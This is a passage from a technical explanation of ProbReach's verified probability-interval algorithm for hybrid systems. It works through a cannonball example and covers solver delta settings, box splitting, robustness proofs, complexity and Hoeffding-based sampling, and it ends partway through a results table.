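Shmarov also ran the same search with δ = 0.001, and this time two boxes were undecided:

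- K from 0.753649902 to 0.753656006
- K from 0.753656006 to 0.753662109

The exact border is at K ≈ 0.753657747, which is in the second box, so that box is mixed: some of its values reach the goal and others don't. Both "delta-sat" answers are true, and reducing δ can't change them. The tool can only split the box, and the half that contains the border will also be mixed.

Every value in the first box falls short of the goal, so the correct verdict was "outside". The tool did not return it because the first query gave a false alarm. Near the border, the landing distance changes by about 96 metres per unit of K, so launches in this box land 0.17 to 0.75 millimetres short of the 100-metre mark. A δ of 0.001 relaxes the mark by 1 millimetre, which is enough to make the weakened query true.

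With δ = 0.000001 the tool correctly excluded the box. This was the only possible answer, because all the relaxations together gain the ball only about 0.003 millimetres, even though the weakening also relaxes the condition that the ball is at ground level when it lands.

Near misses don't always cause false alarms. At the coarser setting, the next box down, from 0.753637695 to 0.753649902, also contained launches that missed by less than a millimetre. Either answer would have been correct for that box, but the solver still returned "unsat", the more informative one.

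A user can't tell from the label "undecided" which of the two causes applies. The workshop paper describes every undecided box as mixed, but the cannonball example shows that this is wrong. Shmarov and Zuliani list both causes in their 2017 slides. A user can sometimes find out that a box is mixed by running the procedure on single values, which are boxes of zero width. For the box from 0.7 to 0.8, the cannonball falls about 5 metres short at K = 0.7 and clears the mark by 4.6 metres at K = 0.8. An "outside" verdict for the first value and an "inside" verdict for the second would prove that the box is mixed.

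### Choosing delta

Shmarov and Zuliani pointed out in 2014 that no fixed δ is small enough for every box, because values in boxes nearer the border reach or miss the goal by smaller margins. In the workshop paper, they therefore set δ to a fraction of the box's shortest side, so that δ shrinks with the box. In their experiments, a fraction of 0.001 was a good compromise between false alarms and running time.

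The rule in the thesis uses only the sides of the box that belong to random parameters. If there are no random parameters, δ stays at the value the user chose, as it did in the search for the cannonball's goal set. If δ had been 0.001 times the width of the falsely undecided box, or about 0.000000006, it would have been small enough to exclude the box.

Even the scaled version is only a rule of thumb, because it compares the width of the box, which is a range of bounce factors, with the goal, which is a distance in metres. The rule works for the cannonball because a small change in K moves the landing point a long way. If the outcome hardly depended on the parameter, the margins could be smaller than δ even for boxes well away from the border.

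Using an extremely small δ everywhere could take a lot of computation. In the worst case, the solver examines (1/δ)ⁿ boxes internally, where n is the number of variables. When the speed and angle are fixed, the cannonball's first query has three variables, K and the two flight times, so making δ a thousand times smaller multiplies the worst-case number of boxes by a billion. Solvers often do much better than this, but the worst case explains why ProbReach starts with a coarse δ on large boxes and reduces it only as the boxes get smaller.

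## From decided boxes to a guaranteed probability interval

The reachability probability is at least the total probability of the boxes inside the goal set, because every parameter value in them leads to the goal. It is at most 1 minus the total probability of the boxes outside the goal set, because no value in them leads to the goal. These two limits form a probability enclosure, an interval guaranteed to contain the model's reachability probability. The rest of the algorithm narrows this interval by splitting undecided boxes.

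### The algorithm

For a model with no nondeterministic parameters, Shmarov's procedure keeps a lower limit a, an upper limit b and a queue of boxes. The user chooses a target width ε.

1. Set a = 0 and b = 1, and put the whole range of the random parameters in the queue as a single box.
2. Take a box from the queue and compute a number c that is at most the box's probability, and very close to it.
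3. Run the two queries on the box. If it is inside the goal set, add c to a. If it is outside, subtract c from b. If it is undecided, halve it along every side and set the pieces aside.
4. When the queue is empty, stop if b − a is at most ε. Otherwise move the pieces into the queue and return to step 2.

The interval [a, b] contains the true reachability probability throughout the run. It starts as [0, 1], which contains any probability. Adding c for an inside box keeps a at or below the total probability of the inside boxes, because c is never more than the box's true probability. For the same reason, subtracting c for an outside box never takes b below the true reachability probability. The algorithm never counts any probability twice, because the pieces of a split box share only their edges, which have probability zero under a continuous distribution.

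Apart from small errors in c, the width of the interval is the total probability of the parameter values that the solver has not yet decided.

### A run by hand

With the cannonball's bounce factor fixed at 0.7 and its angle at 0.7854 radians (45 degrees), the speed is the only random parameter. By the closed form, the ball needs a speed of at least 25.646 metres per second, and the probability of a speed that high is 0.41475. The algorithm needs a bounded range of speeds, so the normal distribution is cut at 16 and 34, three standard deviations either side of the mean. The example also assumes that the solver decides every box that does not contain the threshold.

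| Halving | Newly decided box | Its probability | Still undecided | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | none | – | 16 to 34 | [0, 1] |
| 1 | 16 to 25, outside | 0.4987 | 25 to 34 | [0, 0.5014] |
| 2 | 29.5 to 34, inside | 0.0655 | 25 to 29.5 | [0.0654, 0.5014] |
| 3 | 27.25 to 29.5, inside | 0.1598 | 25 to 27.25 | [0.2252, 0.5014] |
| 4 | 26.125 to 27.25, inside | 0.1272 | 25 to 26.125 | [0.3524, 0.5014] |
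| 5 | 25 to 25.5625, outside | 0.0744 | 25.5625 to 26.125 | [0.3524, 0.4270] |

The table rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, because rounding to the nearest digit could leave the true value outside the interval. Each halving here moves only one limit, depending on which side of the threshold the decided half lies. A sixth halving would place the speeds from 25.84 to 26.125 inside the goal set and raise the lower limit to 0.3879.

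### Stopping early and sharing the work

Since every interval in the table contains 0.41475, a user can stop the run at any row and still have a correct result. The first version of Shmarov and Zuliani's tool supports this by printing the interval whenever a bound changes and accepting a time limit. A wide interval is often enough. An engineer who only has to show that the probability is below 0.6 can stop after one halving, and one who has to show that it is at least 0.35 can stop after four.

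The boxes in a round are also independent, so the tool can test them on several processor cores at once. The 2015 version uses all the available cores but one. In a run like the one above, each round leaves a single undecided box, and splitting it once would produce only two pieces and leave most of the cores idle. The tool therefore keeps splitting undecided boxes until there are enough pieces for all the cores it uses. The extra splitting can't make the interval wrong, but it may lead to unnecessary queries. With 24 cores, Shmarov and Zuliani measured a speed-up of 8 to 10 times. Cores that finish early stand idle until the slowest box in the round is done, which probably explains part of the gap between the speed-up and the number of cores. The authors planned to replace the rounds with one shared queue, and Shmarov still listed better load balancing as future work in 2018.

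### How much probability a box holds

The guarantee would be worthless if the box probabilities were ordinary floating-point estimates. For a continuous parameter, the probability of an interval is the area under the density function, and ProbReach computes it with Simpson's rule, which estimates an area from the height of the curve at both ends and in the middle. For a function f between p and q, with midpoint m, the rule with its error term is

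∫ f(x) dx = (q − p)/6 · [f(p) + 4f(m) + f(q)] − (q − p)⁵/2880 · f⁗(γ).

Here f⁗ is the fourth derivative of f, and γ is some point between p and q. Ordinary programs drop the last term because γ is unknown. ProbReach keeps it and replaces γ with the whole interval from p to q. Interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers and rounds them outwards, then gives a range that contains every possible value of f⁗(γ). The formula therefore gives a range that must contain the exact area.

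For example, the third halving above put speeds from 27.25 to 29.5 inside the goal set. These are 0.75 to 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. In those units the three heights are 0.30114, 0.21188 and 0.12952, and the first part of the formula gives 0.159770. The fourth derivative of the normal density stays between −0.7400 and −0.0176 on this interval, and the factor in front of it is 0.75⁵/2880, or about 0.0000824. The error term therefore adds between 0.000001 and 0.000061, so the box's probability is between 0.15977 and 0.15984. The actual probability is about 0.15982. The algorithm uses the lower end, 0.15977, as c.

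If the range is too wide, the tool halves the interval and adds up the results for the two halves. This improves the precision quickly because the error term contains the fifth power of the interval's length. In the example, one halving makes the uncertainty 32 times smaller. Shmarov allows each box an error in proportion to its size, so that the total error stays within a fixed limit. With a target width of 0.01 and speeds cut at 16 and 34, the limit for this box would be about 0.0009, and the error from a single application of the rule is well below that.

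The method needs a density with a continuous fourth derivative. Normal and exponential densities qualify over the ranges where they are positive. A triangular density has corners, so a user would first have to divide its range at each corner.

When a model has several continuous random parameters, a box's probability is the product of the probabilities of its sides, because the parameters are independent. Errors multiply too, so the tool has to integrate each parameter more precisely than the final product requires. Suppose that it encloses the probability of side i in [eᵢ, eᵢ + ξ]. The product then lies between e₁e₂…eₙ and (e₁ + ξ)(e₂ + ξ)…(eₙ + ξ). The gap between these is widest when every eᵢ is 1, its largest possible value, and so the error in the product is at most

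(1 + ξ)ⁿ − 1.

For an error of at most 0.001, ξ must be just under 0.0005 with two parameters and just under 0.0001 with ten. The required precision grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters and is easy to meet. Splitting takes much more computation, because halving a box along each of ten sides produces 1,024 pieces.

### Cutting off the tails

A normally distributed speed has no upper or lower limit, but a delta-complete solver accepts only bounded variables, so the tool has to discard the tails of the distribution. The user sets a limit κ on the discarded probability, smaller than the target width ε, and the tool widens the range of speeds until the validated integral of the density over that range is at least 1 − κ. With n independent parameters, each parameter's range has to contain a probability of at least (1 − κ)^(1/n), so that the joint probability is at least 1 − κ.

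The upper limit still includes the probability of the discarded values, because it starts at 1 and falls only when the solver places a box outside the goal set, and the solver never tests the tails. This is equivalent to assuming that every discarded speed reaches the goal. For the cannonball, that assumption is true above 34 metres per second and false below 16, but the interval is valid either way.

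The tails also limit how narrow the interval can become. Cutting at three standard deviations leaves out a probability of 0.0027, so the run above could never narrow the interval beyond [0.4134, 0.4162], no matter how many times it split the remaining box. A target width of 0.001 requires a wider range. With κ = 0.0001, a symmetric cut would be at about 13.3 and 36.7 metres per second, and twelve halvings would be enough.

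The first ProbReach paper misprints this condition. Shmarov and Zuliani require the retained probability to exceed (1 − t)ε, where t is the share of ε that they allow for the tails. In the notation used here, that bound is ε − κ, but it should be 1 − κ. With ε = 0.001 and κ = 0.0001, the printed bound is only 0.0009, so keeping just the speeds from 25 to 25.007 would satisfy it and leave more than 99.9% of the distribution untested. Shmarov and Zuliani print the condition correctly in their 2015 follow-up.

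The misprint cannot be in the program, because the program's intervals would then have been almost 1 wide. For the thermostat, whose probability was about 0.0067 when calculated by hand, the first paper reports an interval from 0.006678444555 to 0.0066784456, which is about a billionth wide.

A second mistake makes the pseudo-code count the tail twice in the upper limit. In the longer 2014 paper, Shmarov and Zuliani prove the method correct with an upper limit that starts at the probability of the retained range and then adds the tail. Their pseudo-code starts at 1, which already includes the tail, and adds the tail again. The pseudo-code in both 2015 papers does the same, but the version in the thesis counts the tail once. The mistake can only make the upper limit too high, so the interval is still valid, but the tool has to split more boxes to reach the target width.

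### Discrete random parameters

The full cannonball model also has a random angle. Shmarov and Zuliani handle discrete parameters by substituting each combination of values into the model, which gives a separate system with only continuous random parameters. They compute an interval for each system, multiply both limits of the interval by the probability of that combination, and add the results.

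Five halvings of the range from 16 to 34 give the interval [0.1729, 0.2280] at both 60 and 30 degrees, which together have a probability of 0.1. Combining this with the interval for 45 degrees, which has a probability of 0.9, gives

0.9 × [0.3524, 0.4270] + 0.1 × [0.1729, 0.2280] = [0.3344, 0.4071],

which contains the exact value of 0.39296. Because the weights add up to 1, the combined interval is never wider than the widest of its parts. Rare combinations also need less precision than common ones. For instance, the 30-degree launch has a probability of 0.01, so an interval of width 0.05 for it adds only 0.0005 to the total.

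A discrete value can't be halved, so if the solver fails to decide a system that has no continuous random parameters, that combination of values adds nothing to the lower limit and its whole probability stays in the upper one. For example, if the speed is fixed at 25 and the bounce factor is so close to 0.7537 that the solver can't decide the 45-degree launch, the interval would be [0, 0.9], because the other two angles never succeed.

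Shmarov ran the tool on the three-angle model with a bounce factor of 0.7 and a target width of 0.001. It returned [0.392681179, 0.393270279], which is 0.0006 wide and contains the exact probability.

A second run, with a target width of 0.00001, returned [0.392956194, 0.392963577]. Shmarov writes that both intervals contain the exact probability, which he gives as 0.392964374. The second interval does not contain this value, because its upper limit is 0.0000008 too low. Rounding the angles to four decimal places does not explain the discrepancy, because 0.392964374 is already the probability for the rounded angles. The exact angles give 0.392964681, which is further from the interval.

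An error of this size makes no practical difference for a cannonball, but ProbReach is meant to guarantee that such errors cannot happen. The proof covers only the algorithm, so the mistake could be in the program, the libraries it calls, the model file or the copying of digits into a thesis. It is worth checking the last digits of a ProbReach interval by another method before relying on them.

### One interval for each range of bounce factors

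So far the bounce factor K has been fixed at 0.7. In the original model it is nondeterministic, so a box combines a range of speeds with a range of bounce factors.

Splitting the speeds is no longer enough. At 45 degrees the ball needs a speed of 25.646 if the bounce factor K is 0.7, but only 24.445 if K is 0.8. Any speed between these two succeeds for some values of K in that range and fails for others, so it stays undecided however finely the tool divides the speeds. The speed falls between them with probability 0.159, and the probability interval can't be narrower than that until the tool splits the range of K.

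Shmarov's full algorithm therefore keeps a separate probability interval for each range of K, and a list of the speed boxes still undecided for that range. After each round, it halves those speed boxes and the range of K. Both halves of the range start with the current interval, which is valid for them because it was valid for the whole range. The algorithm stops refining a range of K when its probability interval is no wider than ε or the range itself is no wider than a second limit, ρ. The second condition is necessary because the probability can jump at some value of K, as it does when the speed is fixed at 25.

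With ε = 0.001 and ρ = 0.05, the tool returned 14 intervals for the cannonball. The table compares four of them with the lowest and highest values of the exact probability over the same range, calculated from the closed form.

| Bounce factor K | ProbReach's interval | Exact range of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.525 | 0.1439 to 0.1720 | 0.1473 to 0.1698 |
| 0.65 to 0.7 | 0.3111 to 0.4265 | 0.3192 to 0.3930 |
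| 0.7 to 0.725 | 0.3918 to 0.4394 | 0.3930 to 0.4316 |
| 0.85 to 0.9 | 0.6052 to 0.6970 | 0.6257 to 0.6962 |

The third row shows that for every K between 0.7 and 0.725, the probability of reaching 100 metres is between 0.3918 and 0.4394. The probability need not take every value in that interval, and the interval is not an average over K. Together, the 14 intervals prove that the probability is between 0.1439 and 0.6970 for every bounce factor from 0.5 to 0.9.

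None of the 14 intervals came close to the target width of 0.001, and the tool stopped each time because the range of K had become small enough. Eight ranges of width 0.05 should have sufficed, but six of them were halved once more, which Shmarov attributes to floating-point numbers. The interval in the third row is 0.048 wide, mostly because the probability itself varies by 0.039 over that range of K. The rest of the width comes mainly from speed boxes that were still undecided when the tool stopped. The run in the table used an option that reduces this excess by dividing the speeds before the run begins. With ρ = 0.01, the tool returned 64 narrower intervals.

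The same kind of result is useful when the unknown quantity depends on human behaviour. In their 2016 workshop paper, Shmarov and Zuliani model a car that accelerates to 100 kilometres per hour and then brakes. One coefficient of the acceleration is random, and the driver's reaction time is nondeterministic, between 0.8 and 1.5 seconds. The tool computed that the probability of stopping within 300 metres is between 0.266 and 0.469. These bounds hold for any fixed reaction time in that range, so the analysis does not require a guess about how common slow drivers are.

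A wide interval doesn't always mean that the nondeterministic parameter affects the probability. Shmarov tests the tool on a model with a random number r, uniform between 0 and 1, and a nondeterministic number n in the same range. The goal is for r to lie between 0.9n and 0.9n + 0.1. This target is always 0.1 wide, so the probability is exactly 0.1 for every n. But the target moves as n changes, and every r is inside it for some values of n and outside it for others. Until the tool splits the range of n, it can't decide any boxes, and its interval is [0, 1].

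The reason is that each verdict covers every combination of r and n in a box. The interval must therefore hold even if n depends on r, as when an opponent sees r before choosing n. Such an opponent could always hit the target or always miss it. Splitting the range of n limits the opponent's choice. Shmarov's run ended with 128 ranges, and for each of them the narrowest interval this method can give is about 0.093 to 0.107.

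## When the interval can be made as narrow as desired

At any point in a run, the width of the probability interval is the sum of three amounts:

width = probability of the undecided boxes + probability of the discarded tails + integration error.

The user can make the tails and the integration error as small as necessary. So the interval can be made as narrow as the user likes only if the total probability of the undecided boxes falls to zero as the tool keeps halving them and reducing δ. If it doesn't, the interval is still correct but stops shrinking. For a model without nondeterministic parameters, the interval then never reaches the target width, and the program runs until the user stops it.

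Shmarov proves that the width can fall below any target ε for models that have only continuous random parameters and no invariants. The proof has three steps:

1. Small enough boxes fill almost all of the goal set and almost all of its complement.
2. The solver decides each of those boxes once δ is small enough.
3. The tool computes the probabilities of those boxes accurately enough.

Step 2 requires the extra assumption that, for every parameter value, the statements "this value reaches the goal" and "this value fails to reach the goal" are both robust under a small enough δ-weakening.

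The counterexample below with the goal −pt > 0 is Shmarov's own. The other objections to the proof, and the weaker condition that repairs it, follow from the definitions by the short arguments given with them and do not come from the literature.

Step 3 needs a small correction. The proof allows κ for the tails and up to ε − κ for integration error, which together can use up the whole target width and leave nothing for the undecided boxes. Reserving half of ε − κ for those boxes solves the problem. In practice there is usually room for them already, because the error from Simpson's rule is well below its limit.

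### Why the proof needs an extra condition

In their longer 2014 paper, Shmarov and Zuliani state the same result without mentioning robustness. They argue that an undecided interval always contains a smaller interval that lies wholly inside or outside the goal set, and that the solver will decide this smaller interval once δ is small enough. Removing it reduces the undecided probability, so they expect that repeating this step will bring the undecided probability to zero.

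That result cannot hold for every model with computable functions. A counterexample uses the earlier number that is zero if a certain computer program never stops and positive if it does. The model's only variable starts at this number and never changes, the goal is a value above zero, and the random parameter affects nothing. The probability of reaching the goal is then 1 if the program stops and 0 if it doesn't. An interval narrower than 1 can't contain both values, so an algorithm that always found such an interval around the true probability would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

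### Robustness as a margin

Gao and colleagues prove their main theorem by turning each bounded formula into a number. A condition f > 0 or f ≥ 0 becomes the value of f. "And" becomes a minimum, and "or" becomes a maximum. "There exists" becomes the maximum over the variable's range, and "for all" becomes the minimum over that range. The formula is true if the number is positive and false if it is negative. If the number is zero, whether the formula is true depends on which inequalities are strict.

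Weakening the formula by δ adds δ to this number, so a false formula is robust exactly when its number is below zero. A true formula is always robust, because weakening can't make it false.

Let the margin of p, written m(p), be the number for the statement "parameter value p reaches the goal". The opposite statement has the number −m(p). One of the two statements is false, and the false one is robust exactly when m(p) ≠ 0. Shmarov's condition is therefore that m(p) ≠ 0 for every p.

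In Shmarov's counterexample, p is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the goal is that −pt > 0 at some time t between 0 and 1. Only negative values of p reach the goal, so the probability is 0.5. For negative p, −pt is largest at t = 1, and the margin is −p. For all other p, it is largest at t = 0, and the margin is 0.

The positive parameter values, which carry half of the probability, therefore have no margin. For a box of such values, the weakened goal −pt > −δ holds at t = 0, so the solver may return "delta-sat" however small δ is. The lower limit of the interval approaches 0.5 but the upper limit stays at 1, so Shmarov concludes that the width never falls below 0.5.

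That is the worst case, though. A solver could also correctly return "unsat" for the boxes of positive values, and plain interval arithmetic is enough to show that −pt is never positive there. The example proves that ProbReach can't guarantee a narrow interval for this model, but a particular solver might still produce one.

A modeller can restore the guarantee by changing the goal to −pt > 0.001. Parameter values from 0 to 1 then have a margin of −0.001, so the solver must exclude them once δ is below 0.001. The change lowers the probability only from 0.5 to 0.4995. Nearly any other small shift would also work, because at most countably many thresholds can equal the largest value of −pt for a set of parameter values with positive probability.

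Users can't generally check robustness in advance. Gao and colleagues show that an algorithm for checking it could also decide which formulas are true, because a formula that isn't robust must be false, and a δ-complete solver can decide one that is robust. But users don't need to check, because the interval is narrow whenever a run reaches the target width, whether or not the theorem applies.

### Robust almost everywhere is enough

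Requiring robustness at every parameter value is too strong. Suppose we replace the cannonball's differential equations with the closed form for its landing distance. With a bounce factor of 0.7 and an angle of 45 degrees, the margin is then the distance minus 100 metres. It is −5.0 at a speed of 25, zero at 25.646 (the edge of the goal set), and +10.8 at 27.

The margin is zero at every edge of the goal set, because it is a continuous function of the parameters that is at least zero inside the set and at most zero outside. If it were never zero, it would have the same sign throughout the parameter space, and either every parameter value would reach the goal or none would. Read literally, Shmarov's theorem therefore covers only models whose reachability probability is 0 or 1.

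The proof needs much less than this. It is enough that the values with zero margin have a total probability of zero:

- Choose a small number s. The values with margins between −s and s have some total probability, and it shrinks to zero as s does.
- Because the margin is continuous on a closed, bounded range, it changes by less than s/2 within any small enough box.
- If such a box contains a value whose margin is at least s, then all its values have margins above s/2. The number for "some value in the box fails to reach the goal" is therefore below −s/2. Once δ is less than s/2, the weakened formula is false, and the solver has to answer "unsat".
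- The same argument applies to boxes that contain a value with a margin of −s or less.

Only boxes whose margins all lie between −s and s can remain undecided. In the closed-form cannonball example, margins within 1 metre of zero correspond to speeds from 25.52 to 25.77, which have a probability of 0.033. For margins within 1 centimetre of zero, the probability is 0.00033. ProbReach shrinks both the boxes and δ as a run continues, so the interval's width eventually falls below any target larger than the combined contribution of the tails and the integration error.

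The repaired condition also explains why the width guarantee fails when all the random parameters are discrete, as Shmarov and Zuliani warned in 2015. Each value then has a positive probability, so a single value with zero margin is enough to keep the interval wide.

### Goal sets that boxes cannot fill

For step 1, Shmarov proves that every box either lies inside the goal set or contains a smaller box outside the goal set. This doesn't imply that boxes can fill the goal set.

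A fat Cantor set is what remains of the interval from 0 to 1 after removing its middle quarter, then a middle section of length 1/16 from each of the two remaining pieces, then one of length 1/64 from each of the four remaining pieces, and so on. The removed lengths add up to 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2, so the set also has length 1/2. But it contains no interval, because every piece is eventually cut.

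Now let p be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the goal be that p's distance from this set is zero. A program can compute that distance to any precision, so the model is allowed. The probability of reaching the goal is 0.5. Every box contains a smaller box outside the goal set, as in Shmarov's lemma, but no box with positive width lies inside it. Even with exact arithmetic, the solver's lower limit therefore stays at 0 while its upper limit approaches 0.5.

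This set also shows why the last step of the 2014 argument fails. The undecided probability shrinks in every round but never falls below 0.5.

Engineers are unlikely to encounter such a goal set. Polynomials, exponentials, sines and the solutions of differential equations built from them are analytic, meaning that near each point a power series gives their exact values. In a bounded model that uses only analytic functions, the edge of the goal set has zero volume, and therefore zero probability under any density. This establishes step 1 but not step 2, because the function −pt is also analytic, yet the parameter values that give it zero margin fill half the parameter range.

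### Conditions such as "height = 0"

The real cannonball model fails even the repaired condition. Its jump and its goal both require the ball's height h to be zero. The logic of Gao and colleagues has no equals sign, so they write h = 0 as −|h| ≥ 0. −|h| is never positive, and the margin of a conjunction is the smallest margin among its parts. So no parameter value has a positive margin, and every value that reaches the goal has a margin of exactly zero.

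The problem arises in the second query, which checks whether some value in the box fails. A value can fail because the height h is never zero, which is written |h| > 0. The weakened version is |h| > −δ, which is always true, so a solver could return "delta-sat" to the second query for every box and every δ. It would still have to exclude the boxes outside the goal set, but it might never confirm that a box lies inside. For a bounce factor of 0.7, the theory alone guarantees only an interval close to [0, 0.393].

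Rewriting the equality as h ≥ 0 and h ≤ 0 doesn't help, because the minimum of h and −h is also −|h|. The thermostat has the same problem, because its jump condition and invariant together amount to x = 18. Models in which a jump must happen exactly when a quantity crosses a threshold generally contain an equality of this type, either explicitly or through an invariant.

A solver may still return "unsat", because the original formula is false for boxes inside the goal set. One way to prove this uses a change of sign. For the cannonball with a speed of 25, an angle of 45 degrees and any bounce factor from 0.8 to 0.9, the equations put the ball at least 1.1 metres above the ground 2.8 seconds after the bounce and at least 0.8 metres below it at 3.3 seconds. The ball must therefore land between those times, and throughout that period it is more than 103 metres from the start. The same method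 can establish the first landing.

In practice the solver does return "unsat" answers for this model, since otherwise Shmarov's interval for a bounce factor of 0.7 could not have become so narrow. But the theorem doesn't explain this success, so narrow intervals for models with equality conditions are an experimental result and may not carry over to a new model or a different solver. For example, a ball that only grazed the ground would produce no change of sign.

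### What nondeterministic parameters change

If the probability jumps within a range of nondeterministic values, the interval computed for that range is at least as wide as the jump, however small the range is. The width guarantee therefore fails for models such as the cannonball with a fixed speed.

Shmarov argues that the width guarantee holds again if the probability is a continuous function of the nondeterministic parameters and the formulas are robust. The tool can then ignore the lower limit on the size of each range and keep splitting the ranges. He tested this on the cannonball with its random speed and a target width of 0.01, and every interval met the target. The probability varies by about 0.55 over all the bounce factors, so covering it with intervals no wider than 0.01 takes at least 55 ranges.

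Even if the probability is a continuous function of the nondeterministic parameters, the interval can't always be made as narrow as desired. Let r be random and uniform between 0 and 1, and let n be nondeterministic in the same range. If n is at most 0.3, the goal is r ≤ 0.5. If n is larger, the goal is r > 0.5. The probability of reaching the goal is 0.5 for every n, so it is continuous in n. But if a range of n includes values on both sides of 0.3, then for every r, some values of n in the range reach the goal and others don't. The tool therefore can't decide any box, and the interval for that range stays at [0, 1].

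The set of successful random values has to change gradually, not just its total probability. This happens if, for each n, the random values with zero margin have probability zero. In the example, every r has zero margin at n = 0.3, so the condition fails. The closed-form cannonball meets the condition because the required speed changes smoothly with the bounce factor.

### How the cost grows

A narrow interval may take too long to compute even when it is possible in principle. Each split can turn an n-dimensional box into 2ⁿ smaller ones, so Shmarov concludes that the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

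The required precision matters as well. Suppose that the edge of the goal set is a smooth surface and that the solver decides every box that doesn't touch it. After i rounds of halving, the tool has divided each side into 2^i pieces. Roughly 2^(i(n−1)) boxes touch the edge, and their total probability is proportional to 2^(−i). Ten rounds reduce the undecided probability by a factor of about a thousand. Ignoring constant factors, the number of undecided boxes is then:

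| Continuous random parameters | Undecided boxes after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 million |
| 4 | 1 billion |

Each query takes longer to solve as the reachability depth increases, because every jump adds a time variable and the solver's worst-case running time is exponential in the number of variables. The number of mode sequences can also grow exponentially with depth. If every mode has two possible jumps, there may be 2^l sequences of l jumps to check.

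In 2014, Shmarov and Zuliani gave a formal upper bound on the algorithm's complexity. For models whose functions are easy to compute and don't come from differential equations, the bound is the third level of the polynomial hierarchy, which extends NP by allowing more alternations of "there exists" and "for all".

That bound is almost certainly too low. Take n random parameters, each uniform between 0 and 1, and treat a value above 0.5 as "true" and any other value as "false". Let the goal be reached when a given Boolean formula is true. The reachability probability is then the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ⁿ, and an interval narrower than 2^(−n) determines that number exactly. Seinosuke Toda proved that an efficient way of counting satisfying assignments would solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. If the published bound were right, the hierarchy would therefore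 collapse to one of its lower levels, which most complexity theorists think does not happen. The proof relies on guessing a division of the parameter space into boxes and checking it in time polynomial in the number of boxes, but that number can be exponential.

The 2014 paper states that the problem is PSPACE-complete for models with differential equations. The counting argument doesn't contradict this, because a program with limited memory can go through exponentially many assignments one at a time.

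Much of the splitting may be unnecessary, because the tool halves every parameter's range equally often, even when the parameter hardly affects the outcome. Shmarov suggests choosing splits with sensitivity analysis, which measures how strongly each parameter influences the system. He also suggests splitting a nondeterministic range only once further splitting of the random parameters barely changes the probability interval for that range.

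## Estimating the probability from samples when some cannot be decided

ProbReach can also estimate the probability by sampling, which avoids the exponential growth in the number of boxes. It draws random values for the parameters, checks whether the system reaches the goal with those values, and repeats this thousands of times. Reaching a given accuracy takes no more draws with ten random parameters than with one. The result is a confidence interval instead of an enclosure, so it has a small stated chance of being wrong.

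Sampling is weakest for very narrow intervals, because halving the width takes four times as many samples. If the goal set has a smooth edge, halving the width of an enclosure multiplies the number of undecided boxes by about 2^(n−1), where n is the number of continuous random parameters. The work therefore grows equally fast for both methods with three parameters, and more slowly for sampling with four or more.

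### Two bounds on an unknown outcome

Let X be 1 if the drawn values lead to the goal and 0 if they don't. The reachability probability is the expected value of X, and the textbook formulas for Monte Carlo error apply only if the program can determine X for each sample. For a hybrid system it often can't. Suppose the goal is to exceed a temperature limit, and some runs exceed it for only a thousandth of a second. A simulator that checks the temperature every hundredth of a second will miss about nine in ten of these runs. Taking more samples only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong probability.

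A delta-complete solver can also fail to determine X, but its output shows when this happens. A drawn value is a parameter box of zero width, so it can't contain both values that reach the goal and values that don't. The solver can still leave it undecided if the system reaches or misses the goal by a small margin.

Shmarov deals with this by replacing X with two variables that the program can always compute:

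- X⁻ is 1 if the solver proves that the drawn values reach the goal, and 0 otherwise.
- X⁺ is 0 if the solver proves that they miss the goal, and 1 otherwise.

An undecided sample has X⁻ = 0 and X⁺ = 1, so X⁻ ≤ X ≤ X⁺ for every sample. The reachability probability therefore lies between the expected values of X⁻ and X⁺. If 1,000 samples contain 390 proven successes, 605 proven failures and 5 undecided cases, the average of X⁻ is 0.390 and the average of X⁺ is 0.395. Discarding the undecided samples would be a mistake because it assumes that they succeed as often as the others, when they come from near the edge of the goal set and could all be failures.

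An earlier tool, SReach, uses only the upper variable. It uses dReach to check whether each sampled system can reach the goal and, as *SReach* explains, counts every "delta-sat" as a success. One query per sample takes less computation than two, and the overestimate is safe for an engineer who needs an upper limit on the probability of an accident. But the lower end of SReach's interval is not a lower limit on the true probability. In Shmarov's example with the goal −pt > 0, the true probability is 0.5, but a solver may return "delta-sat" for every sample. SReach would then report an interval close to 1, and more samples would only narrow it. SReach's guarantee of arbitrarily small error therefore applies only to the overestimated probability.

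SReach handles some models that ProbReach can't, including those with random jumps. It draws the outcome of every random jump before the run starts, so the model's free choices can depend on outcomes that come later in the run, which can raise the estimate further. Draws often repeat, so SReach stores earlier answers and reuses them. On one example with 658 samples, this cut the running time from 11,291 seconds to 3,296.

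### An interval from Hoeffding's inequality

By Hoeffding's inequality, if n independent samples all lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their average exceeds its expected value by ξ or more is at most e^(−2nξ²). The same bound applies to the probability that the average falls below its expected value by ξ or more.

Let m⁻ and m⁺ be the averages of X⁻ and X⁺ over the same n samples. Shmarov's interval runs from m⁻ − ξ to m⁺ + ξ, and there are two ways for it to miss the reachability probability Pr:

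- Pr is below m⁻ − ξ. The expected value of X⁻ is no higher than Pr, so m⁻ must be too high by at least ξ. This has probability at most e^(−2nξ²).
- Pr is above m⁺ + ξ. The expected value of X⁺ is no lower than Pr, so m⁺ must be too low by at least ξ. This also has probability at most e^(−2nξ²).

The interval therefore fails with probability at most 2e^(−2nξ²). The two averages depend on each other because they come from the same samples, but adding the two failure probabilities still gives a valid bound.

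In their 2017 slides, Shmarov and Zuliani argue more loosely. They take an interval with confidence c for each of the two variables and also assign confidence c to the combined interval. This works here because Hoeffding's inequality splits each interval's risk of error equally between its two sides, and the combined interval uses only one side of each. It doesn't hold for intervals in general, since two 1% risks can add up to 2%.

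Setting the failure probability to 1 − c gives the number of samples:

n = ln(2/(1 − c)) / (2ξ²).

For a width of 0.01 (ξ = 0.005) and a confidence of 0.99, this is 105,967 samples. Shmarov prints the same formula in his pseudo-code, but his results table has 119,780 samples for this case. Replacing c with √c in the formula gives that number and the other sample sizes in his table, 479,117 and 663,504. The program probably gives each of the two variables a confidence of √c, so that the product of the two confidences is c. It uses 13% more samples than necessary, but this does no harm, because 119,780 samples justify a confidence of 99.5%.

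The table shows the results for the cannonball with a bounce factor of 0.7, where the exact probability is 0.39296. The next subsection describes the Bayesian method.

| Method | δ | Interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.001 | 0.389241 to 0.399306 | 119,780 |
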